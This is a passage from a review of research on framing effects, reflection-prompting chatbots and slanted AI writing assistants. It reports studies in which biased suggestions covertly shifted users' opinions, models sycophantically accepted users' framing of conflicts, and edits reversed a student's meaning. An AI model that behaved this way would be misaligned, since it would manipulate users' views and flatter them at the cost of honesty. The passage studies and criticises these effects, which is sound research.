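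The same loss of feeling can also affect judgments that are not usually considered biased. The 2026 review describes experiments in which Chinese speakers rated illnesses such as flu and breast cancer as less severe, less painful and easier to treat when they read about them in English. A patient reading in a second language might be less swayed by a mortality rate, but also less worried by a symptom that needs medical attention.

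## Experiments with AI that asks people to reflect

A chatbot can ask people to reflect while they are deciding, and unlike a printed instruction, it can adapt its questions to their answers. It can also present the other side of an issue to someone who is thinking alone. So it could combine extra time, reason-giving and a counter-frame, which most researchers have tested separately. Few experiments have tried this, and most of them measured something other than framing effects.

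### A neutral chatbot before a group discussion

The most thorough test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. The groups each discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some Medicaid recipients to work or study, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

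Everyone read a short, neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- Some reflected on their view in conversation with a chatbot.
- Some reflected alone in writing, following three sets of questions. What was their view, and the main consideration behind it? What did they know, and what were they assuming? How might someone who disagreed reason about the policy?
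- The control group watched an unrelated video.

They rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people from the same condition, and then gave a final rating.

The chatbot covered the same topics as the written questions. Li and colleagues instructed it not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticize anyone's view, or try to make anyone less extreme. It could also ask people to explain, step by step, how the policy would work in practice. The researchers took this idea from a 2013 study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, in which explaining how a policy works made people less extreme, apparently because they discovered how little they knew about it.

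Li and colleagues measured the quality of the discussions with an index that rates each message on features such as whether it gives reasons, respects counterarguments and looks for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and groups that had written alone (*d* = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Solitary writing made no detectable difference compared with the video.

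The same AI model asked the reflection questions and graded the discussions, so its grades might have favored the kind of talk its questions encouraged. Human raters also scored 108 messages. On the messages that both the raters and the AI judged relevant to the policy, their total scores had a correlation of 0.70, which is reassuring. But on respect for counterarguments, which matters most here, they gave the same score only 43% of the time.

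The chatbot helped most in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38 compared with the video). It made no visible difference in the 88 like-minded groups, though that is too few groups to rule out a similar benefit. Members of the like-minded groups became more extreme as they talked, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while those in divided groups barely changed. Yaniv found something similar in groups whose members had all read the same frame.

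People who answered the questions in writing, without the chatbot, held slightly more extreme views afterward than people who had watched the video (*d* = 0.14, or 0.13 points on the same scale). The result is fragile, because it was one of 18 exploratory comparisons and only just reached significance (p = 0.041). It does fit query theory, because the written questions asked people for the main reason behind their own view first and for the opposing view last, the order that left large framing effects in the experiments by Wall and colleagues. The chatbot's users fell between the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot prevents this shift.

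### Whether the chatbot steered opinions

More people changed their rating after talking to the chatbot than after writing alone or watching the video, but by the end of the session ratings had changed about equally in all three conditions.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during reflection | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
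| Average change during reflection | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average change from first rating to last | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

Some of the movement came from people answering the same question inconsistently, since even those who watched an unrelated video sometimes changed their rating. The video group moved more than the chatbot group during the group discussion (0.70 points against 0.55), so the chatbot seems mainly to have brought forward changes that discussion would have caused anyway. But some people must have changed their minds while reflecting and then moved back while talking, because the chatbot group moved 0.97 points over the two stages (0.42 + 0.55) yet ended up only 0.73 points from where it began.

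Li and colleagues infer from the equal totals that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. The size of a change is weak evidence for this because it ignores direction. The average change is one point whether ten people all move one point toward a policy or five move one point toward it and five move one point away. The direction of change is more useful evidence, and it did not differ between the conditions. Over the whole session, average support fell by 0.34 points for facial recognition and by 0.33 for the Medicaid requirement, and it hardly changed for ending broadcasting funds.

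These results make a large push in one direction unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. Each condition had about 130 people per policy. If their individual changes had a standard deviation of around 1.2 points, the difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, nearly as large as the drop in support for facial recognition. The figures on direction were also collected after the discussion, which may have undone some of the chatbot's influence.

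The chatbot could also have influenced people without changing their average rating. Its instructions included each person's starting rating and allowed it to raise one competing consideration. Reminding opponents of facial recognition about safety, and supporters about privacy, would bring the two sides closer together without changing the average. In one conversation, the chatbot told a strong opponent who was worried about privacy that a supporter might consider quick identification of suspects a necessary trade-off for public safety. The participant remained strongly opposed, but acknowledged in the group discussion that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people.

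Another chatbot might have asked this person about wrongful arrests instead. Li and colleagues can't say how much that choice matters, because they never varied the chatbot's framing and everyone who used it got the same neutral instructions. To measure the effect of framing, they would have to give some people a chatbot that stresses safety and others one that stresses privacy, then compare their opinions afterward. They acknowledge that even a carefully neutral chatbot could steer people unintentionally, and that ordinary commercial chatbots are designed to answer questions rather than help people reflect.

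### Questions instead of explanations

In an earlier study, *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some people got an explanation from an AI system, some got the same kind of information phrased as a question, and others got no help. Those who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups.

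The AI in this experiment was always right, so its questions directed people toward real flaws. Questions from an AI that had misjudged a statement could have directed them toward a flaw that wasn't there. The task also had correct answers, unlike the disease problem but like the reasoning problems on which Isler and colleagues found that justification helps.

The method has since spread. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* offers it to designers as a way to reduce overreliance on AI, but warns that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them on actual users. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that questions students about their argumentative essays without writing any of the text. It looks for weak points in an essay, generates eight questions about them and selects one to start the conversation. They tested it against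 an ordinary educational chatbot with 65 secondary-school students. About 40% of the students improved their essay scores. Students who used the questioning chatbot spent more of their conversation on ideas (56% against 44%), but the study was too small to establish whether their essays improved more.

AI may help people reach better answers during a conversation without improving how they think afterward. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in the misinformation they covered. But when people were tested on new claims without the AI's help, they showed no lasting improvement at recognizing misinformation. If reflection prompts work the same way, people would need them every time they encounter a frame.

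Other designers add steps that make users stop and think before they accept an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such steps on the plans that an AI writes before it carries out a task. The steps changed how people evaluated the AI's output, and different kinds of critical thinking had different effects on trust and effort. Such steps can help keep people from accepting bad work too readily, but people may still accept a slanted description after checking it, because everything in it may be true.

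Systems that support deep reflection still seem to be rare. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) reviewed 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026 and scored them on seven qualities, including whether they leave room for interpretation and let people set the pace. Only 12 helped people go beyond describing their experience, and 20 met the paper's definition of reflective computing. Systems for working and deciding with AI scored among the lowest, along with persuasive technology. Akhtar chose well-known examples instead of sampling at random, so these counts don't show how common such systems are overall.

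### AI that rewrites people's own thoughts

An AI can also reframe what people have said about themselves. Therapists use cognitive reframing to help people move from a discouraging interpretation of events to a more constructive one, such as from "I failed" to "I'm learning." The new interpretation is in effect an emphasis frame.

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person. After reading the new version, 75% of participants reported less intense emotion. The study had no comparison group, so some of this relief might have come from writing about the experience or from the passing of time.

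Many participants saw the rewritten thoughts as an extension of their own thinking. One felt they were "really coming from me," and several compared the AI to a mirror. Another had never considered whether a past relationship was beneficial until the AI used that word, which led her to think about the relationship differently. The word introduced a new consideration, much as a newspaper does when it describes a rally as a matter of free speech.

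But 78.6% also reported less ownership of the text, with an average drop of 1.93 points on a five-point scale. This is hardly surprising, since the AI had written it. The two results are compatible because people can adopt an idea from a sentence they know isn't theirs.

Some participants resisted the AI's reframing of their accounts. One changed a firm commitment in the text because she didn't feel certain enough to say it aloud. Another complained that the AI had smoothed over the tension she wanted to keep in her story. These reactions suggest that people notice a frame more easily when it contradicts their own experience. They can't check a frame this way when an AI describes a policy they know little about. Yang and colleagues also didn't vary how the AI reframed the accounts, so they couldn't measure a framing effect.

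### Suggestions that favor one side

Experiments on writing assistants come closer to measuring how a slanted AI affects opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others used one set up to argue that it is bad. Afterward, the participants reported their own opinions in a survey, and 500 independent judges evaluated the posts. The assistant influenced both the posts and the reported opinions.

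Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. As some of them typed, an assistant offered phrases of about 24 words in favor of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the position it favored than the opinions of people who wrote without help.

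A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and the list shifted opinions less than the suggestions did. The list supplied information too, so the suggestions' effect wasn't due only to new information. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions also shifted. Presumably many of them disagreed with the suggestions, so it is harder to explain their shift by saying they already agreed.

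The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used it moved from their earlier position toward its side, while the control group did not.

Most people who saw slanted suggestions still rated the assistant as reasonable and balanced. Li's participants mostly rated their chatbot as neutral too. Given its instructions, they may have been right, but such ratings can't establish that an AI is neutral.

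Williams-Ceci and her colleagues didn't design the experiments to find out why opinions shifted. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. Or the suggestions may have made arguments for one side easier to recall, as query theory would predict. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, supports the last explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant offered, and those ideas influenced what felt natural to write next. Someone can therefore judge every suggestion honestly and still produce a one-sided essay. The study is not strictly causal, so it is better evidence about how this influence might work than about how strong it is.

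### Warnings and disclosure

In the second writing experiment, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterward. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The result surprised the team because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. But misinformation contains a false claim that people can reject, whereas a slanted suggestion may be accurate but incomplete.

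A more pointed warning made ChatGPT somewhat less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources favoring the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

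| Message before the conversation | Average drop in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | – |
| Biased toward the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same, with Altman and a politician | 0.86 points | 28% |

The warning clearly reduced persuasion, by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%), but most of the persuasive effect remained. A milder message, which described a general bias that AI companies try to correct, reduced persuasion less than either partisan message did. This fits the finding by Ghasemi, Harris and Newell that framing effects shrink when the speaker is a rival. A political opponent has a motive to mislead, while an AI with an unspecified bias might be wrong in any direction.

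Another possible reason this warning worked and the one about the writing assistant didn't is that people could argue with the AI in conversation. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with it. A person drafting an essay can ignore a writing assistant's suggestion but can't argue with it.

A warning can make people distrust an AI without protecting them from its framing. The AI defended the consensus among economists, so the warning left more people with a view that most experts consider mistaken. The warning would presumably have had a similar effect if the AI had argued for something false. DiGiuseppe and Robison can't tell whether the warning would reduce a framing effect, because their AI argued for only one side of each question.

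Warnings may also work better after people stop using the AI than while it is helping them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task in which an AI made systematic errors. In the first two, people who learned how often the AI was wrong, or just that it could be, made fewer errors and copied its bias less. In the third, a general warning reduced copying once people were working on their own, but didn't stop them from following bad suggestions while the AI was giving them. Warnings had the same weakness in the writing experiments, although opinions about the death penalty, unlike classifications, have no right answer.

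### Varying the framing and the reflection together

None of these experiments varied both the AI's framing and a prompt to reflect. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) comes closest. Before a series of writing tasks, some participants saw a description of the values behind the AI. Others answered a survey about their own values and then saw the AI's. Some of this second group saw both sets of values side by side. A control group got neither the description nor the survey before writing. Learning about the AI's values made people rely on it less.

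Some people answered questions about their own values, which is a form of reflection, before seeing the AI's values. Comparing them with people who saw only the AI's values shows what this reflection adds to disclosure. But no group answered the survey and then wrote without seeing the AI's values, so the experiment can't show what reflection does alone. "Framing" also has a different meaning here, because the researchers changed what people knew about the AI, whereas a framing experiment changes how the AI describes an issue.

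We can't fill the gap by combining the separate results. Li and colleagues found that reflecting with a neutral chatbot left average opinions about the same as they would have been without it, but nobody in their experiment had been given a slanted description to correct. After reading one-sided suggestions, people might use the same seven minutes to notice what the suggestions left out, or to build a stronger case from the arguments they had just read. *Reactive Writers* recommends combining biased ideas with self-reflection in future causal experiments. The simplest version would have people write with the slanted assistant from Williams-Ceci's experiments, have a random half of them reflect with Li's chatbot afterward, and check whether the half-point shift is smaller in that half.

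## Whether AI prompts remove the system's framing or relocate it

The same AI system usually writes both the description of a choice and the questions that help someone think about it. Reflection could therefore weaken the influence of the description while the questions reintroduce the same slant. To show whether the slant was removed or just moved into the questions, an experiment must vary the questions as well as the description.

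### Where framing can enter a conversation

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job for a start-up that would pay her 20% more and has a 70% chance of surviving three years. The chatbot describes the choice and asks questions to help her think it over. It could favor the start-up at five points in the conversation without telling her anything false.

| Point in the conversation | A version that favors the start-up | A related finding in people |
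|---|---|---|
| First description | "A 70% chance of surviving," instead of a 30% chance of closing | 18% chose radiation over surgery given survival rates, and 44% given mortality rates |
| Considerations it asks about | Pay and new skills, but not night shifts or colleagues | Support for an extremist rally was 85% after a mention of free speech and 45% after a mention of violence |
| Order of the questions | Reasons to accept come before reasons to stay | The framing effect in the disease problem was about 41 points when people began with the side the frame favored, and 17 when they began with the other |
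| Restatement of her words | "I suppose the money would help" becomes "Financial security matters to you" | Slanted writing suggestions shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale |
| Opposing view | "Some people find change stressful" | A weak opposing argument sometimes left people further from its side than no opposing argument |

The first description carries the presentation frame. The questions, restatements and opposing views that come afterward carry the prompt frame.

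The pharmacist can correct the first description by subtracting 70 from 100, but she can't find a consideration the chatbot left out that way. If it never mentions night shifts, she has to think of them herself while answering questions about pay. She can reject wording that doesn't fit her life, as some of the graduate students did with AI versions of their experiences, but she is less able to judge wording about the start-up because she knows little about it.

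### The presentation effect and the whole effect

The presentation effect is the change in people's choices when experimenters reverse only the first description and keep the prompts the same. The whole effect is the change when they reverse the description and the prompts together. If P(d, q) is the share of people who take the job when the description favors d and the prompts favor q, then

presentation effect = P(accept, q) − P(stay, q), with the same prompts q for both groups

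whole effect = P(accept, accept) − P(stay, stay)

Prompts protect people from framing if the whole effect is smaller than the framing effect without prompts. They relocate the framing if the presentation effect shrinks but the whole effect does not. The figures below are invented to show how the two effects can differ.

| Prompts | Accept, when the description favors accepting | Accept, when the description favors staying | Difference (points) |
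|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Neutral | 53% | 47% | 6 |
| Slanted the same way as the description | 59% | 41% | 18 |

Researchers who tested reflection with neutral prompts would see the framing effect fall from 20 points to 6 and conclude that reflection removes 70% of it. That would be correct for a chatbot whose prompts are also neutral. If the chatbot's prompts lean the same way as its descriptions, the two together have an effect of 18 points, so reflection has removed only 10%.

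If the effects of the two frames add up, the description contributes 6 of the 18 points and the prompts contribute 12. People who read a description that favors accepting and then answer prompts that favor staying would accept 47% of the time, and people with the opposite combination would accept 53%, so choices would follow the prompts. The developer could truthfully report that the description hardly matters, even though the system as a whole is nearly as influential as before.

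The effects of the description's frame and the prompt's frame may not simply add together. A prompt that matches the description might have a larger effect because it builds on the description, or a smaller one because it repeats a point the user has already taken in. Experimenters can check by testing the two mixed combinations as well as the two matching ones.

Distinguishing protection from relocation takes a lot of people. With N participants divided equally among four groups (with and without slanted prompts, in each direction), the standard error of the change in the framing effect is about

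2/√N

With 1,600 people, the standard error of the fall in the framing effect is 5 points, so the experiment would detect a fall from 20 points to 6 four times out of five. But if the observed fall were only 2 points, the 95% interval would run from −8 to 12, which means the prompts might have removed more than half of the effect or made it larger. Estimating the fall to within 3 points would take about 17,000 people making one decision each, or fewer people making several.

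The whole effect also measures only how far a system's framing can move people. A system could have a large whole effect but do little harm if its framing is usually balanced. To know how much users should worry, researchers also need to measure how AI systems frame what they write.

### What models add when they summarize and edit

A summary is often the first description a user reads. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model then classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's classification differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

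Most of these changes were to or from neutral. In the news interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries turned a neutral source negative, and 9% to 13% turned a negative source neutral. At most 4% of any model's summaries changed positive to negative or the reverse. Summaries also tended to resemble the beginning of the source more than the middle or end, so if the pharmacist pasted in a job advertisement that opened with the benefits, the summary might emphasize them.

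The four models were GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open ones, so the rates may be quite different for current systems. Alessa and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that a change in tone would influence readers. Tone is only part of framing, since two summaries can be equally positive but stress different considerations.

Newer models have altered people's meaning even when asked for light edits, although restating a user's own words would seem to leave less room for a slant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had argued that America was not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits,"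 which reverses the student's reason.

The models' revisions increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, while the students' revisions usually changed each category of emotional language by less than 5%. The models may have been acting on some of the expert comments they received on each essay, but the students received the same comments and changed much less.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 55 of them to have access to a chatbot. Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to take no side than those of the group without a chatbot. Participants chose how much to rely on it, so people with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them. Those who used it only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays much like the control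 group's. This is mildly encouraging for reflection prompts, since people who write their own answers use the chatbot more like these lighter users.

### What models take over from the user

The user often describes the choice first. If the pharmacist writes that she is "stuck" in her job, a chatbot that accepts the word will ask how to get unstuck, and the frame will seem to have outside support.

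Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how often chatbots accept a user's account of a conflict. They collected 1,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a personal conflict and other users judged that person to be at fault. They submitted the posts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, both in the consumer apps and through the programming interface (API) that developers and researchers use. An AI judge then recorded whether each reply accepted or challenged the poster's account.

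ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing 29.9 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Together with the other published figures, this implies rates of about 93% in the app and 63% through the API. Gemini's rate was 4.5 points lower in the app, and DeepSeek's barely differed. Klem and Peters couldn't determine what caused the differences, but they matter for anyone testing reflection prompts, because a chatbot may respond differently through an API than in the app people use on their phones.

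These rates probably overstate the problem. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to similar posts to make them more receptive without changing their conclusions. The rewritten replies scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy, one of which tracks whether a reply accepts the user's framing. A reply that begins by acknowledging how the poster sees things may therefore count as accepting a frame it later questions.

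How the user phrases a message also matters. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) scored six models on how far they followed the slant of a user's post. The average score was about 0.35 for assertions and 0.19 for questions, and every model scored lower for questions at every level of commitment tested.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, separated the effect of a user's opinion from the effect of a user's request. They gave six models 160 prompts that covered ten topics and ended in a yes-or-no question. When the user only stated a belief, the models sided with it 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the topic, where 50% means the belief had no influence. When the user also asked for evidence supporting or challenging the belief, the models' answers followed the request 63% to 84% of the time. Even when the question was whether a triangle's angles add up to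 180 degrees, the answers followed the request 75% of the time.

A rate of 50% means that opposite prompts made no difference to the answers, and each point above 50% adds two points of difference. The stated belief moved answers by at most about 14 points in either direction, while the request moved them by 26 to 68. The pharmacist would therefore influence a chatbot more by asking for reasons to join the start-up than by saying she leans toward it. Giving the models more time to reason made no consistent difference, much as people often don't benefit from thinking longer within one frame.

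In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) slanted the question put to a model, a premise attached to it, or both. Experiments with people could do the same by varying the prompts, the description, or both. In one legal example, a model answered yes when asked "Is this a courts question?" and yes again when asked to confirm that it was not. Across nine open models, a model could have good average accuracy yet almost never answer every version of a question correctly.

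### Whether a system can correct its own slant

AI prompts could protect people from framing effects better than most of the exercises researchers have given them. Someone thinking alone usually can't tell which way a description leans, but a chatbot's designer can find out and have the chatbot ask about the other side first. The chatbot can also supply the opposing description, which removed most of the framing effect in Druckman's 2004 experiment.

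Some political theorists hope that AI can avoid framing the question. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) propose "AI reflectors," which would invite people to state their views in their own words, prompt them to reflect, and summarize the views of the whole group. They rate the framing in opinion polls as heavy, in deliberative polls (which survey people after they have discussed an issue) as significant, and in AI reflectors as "None." They argue that a poll limits people to the pollster's options and a citizens' assembly takes up the question its organizers set, while an open-ended question lets people define the problem themselves.

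That is an advantage, but "None" can describe only the opening question. In their design, the AI may go on to offer arguments, other people's experiences and contradictory facts, and someone or something has to select them. The final summary could also be slanted. Revel and Pénigaud themselves worry that people will give in too easily to an AI's suggestion or objection, and that summaries will carry the model's political bias. They recommend that trained facilitators, who are used to watching for pressure in conversations, help researchers look for it in experiments.

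A system that writes both frames may also write one better than the other, even if nobody intends it to. A model inclined to describe the start-up in terms of growth may default to asking about pay and offer only a weak reason to stay. The pharmacist would then see two sides, which looks fair, but one would be presented less persuasively.

The slant may also be harder to notice in a prompt than in a description. She can be wary of a description because the chatbot wrote it, but her answers to its questions are her own. Her reasons may all be sincere, even if she would have given different ones to different questions. Many people in the study of rewritten experiences treated even an AI's sentences as an extension of their own thinking. Reflection could also make her more confident in a choice the system had favored, as happened in Druckman's experiment when people discussed a problem only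 with others who had read the same description.

The optimistic and skeptical arguments are compatible, because the first concerns what a carefully designed chatbot could do and the second concerns what an ordinary chatbot is likely to do. The evidence on summaries, edits and borrowed frames favors the skeptical argument for ordinary chatbots. The neutral chatbot that Li and colleagues tested is closer to the carefully designed kind. They gave it no web access and instructed it to tell people who wanted facts to look them up themselves, which removed one way its framing could reach them. But they didn't reverse its prompts, so they couldn't measure the whole effect of its framing.

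### Remedies and how to test them

Self-correction works well for some models on some tasks. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested whether models give more stereotyped answers when a question is worded negatively, such as who is more emotional, than when it is worded positively, such as who is more rational. In its method, the model rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes guidelines for a fair answer, and revises its first response. Across eight open models, this cut the gap between the two wordings by 92% on a standard test of social bias. Several existing methods lowered the average bias but often left the gap in place.

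The questions in the bias test give too little information to choose anyone, so the correct answer is for the model to say so. The pharmacist's question has no such correct answer, so two balanced descriptions won't settle it. The experiment also measured what models wrote, so it can't show whether the second frame would have its full effect on a person.

For equivalence frames, a simpler remedy is to put the numbers in a standard form before the model gives advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes decisions worded as gains or as losses, with the same probabilities in both versions. Converting the probabilities to a standard form substantially reduced the differences in the models' advice between the two wordings. A chatbot could do the same for the pharmacist by always giving both the chance of survival and the chance of closure. This wouldn't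 help with emphasis frames, because no standard form lists every consideration relevant to a job.

A separate system could write the opposing view. It would need the original facts, because it might repeat the first system's framing if it read only that system's description. Another company's model may not be much more independent. Abdulhai and colleagues found that all three companies' models shifted the student essays toward support for self-driving cars. If all the available models lean the same way, the second opinion will resemble the first. Researchers could compare the overall effect when the same system, another company's system or a person writes the opposing view.

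Users could also write the questions themselves. The system would then not choose the considerations, and a neutral question such as "Should I take this job?" should draw less agreement from the chatbot than a statement of opinion. But people tend to begin with reasons for the option they already prefer, so the pharmacist might ask three questions about the start-up and none about the hospital. A reasonable compromise is for her to list the considerations before she reads any description, and for the chatbot to then ask about all of them in her own words, which also avoids the changes in meaning that models introduce when they paraphrase.

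Randomizing the order of the questions stops a system from always putting the same side first, but the order still influences each user, so randomizing may protect people less than it appears to. In the disease problem, it would leave a framing effect of about 29 points, halfway between the 41 and 17 for the two orders. That is more than the 16 points in the experiment where people listed their thoughts freely, although the figures come from separate samples. If designers know which side a description favors, they should have people begin with the other side. If they don't know, randomizing at least keeps the order from consistently adding to the description's slant.

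Prompts can also overcorrect. In the invented example, prompts that opposed the description left people choosing against it, 47% to 53%. An experiment would have to check that a remedy brings the whole effect close to zero, not just that most people no longer choose in line with the description.

Running such experiments on simulated users would be far cheaper than recruiting 17,000 people, but the evidence so far suggests that the results would mislead developers. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people who saw a favorable wording of two topics, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, began with more support for them. Their later changes of belief did not differ reliably by wording on any topic, so there was no sign that the initial gap closed. Three of the models that simulated these people showed a difference on at least one topic,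 and each time the simulated beliefs moved away from the initial wording. On one topic, real participants' beliefs changed by −0.43 under one wording and −0.36 under the other, while those simulated by Claude Opus 4.6 changed by −0.50 and −0.13. A developer who relied on the simulation could wrongly conclude that people were correcting for the system's framing.
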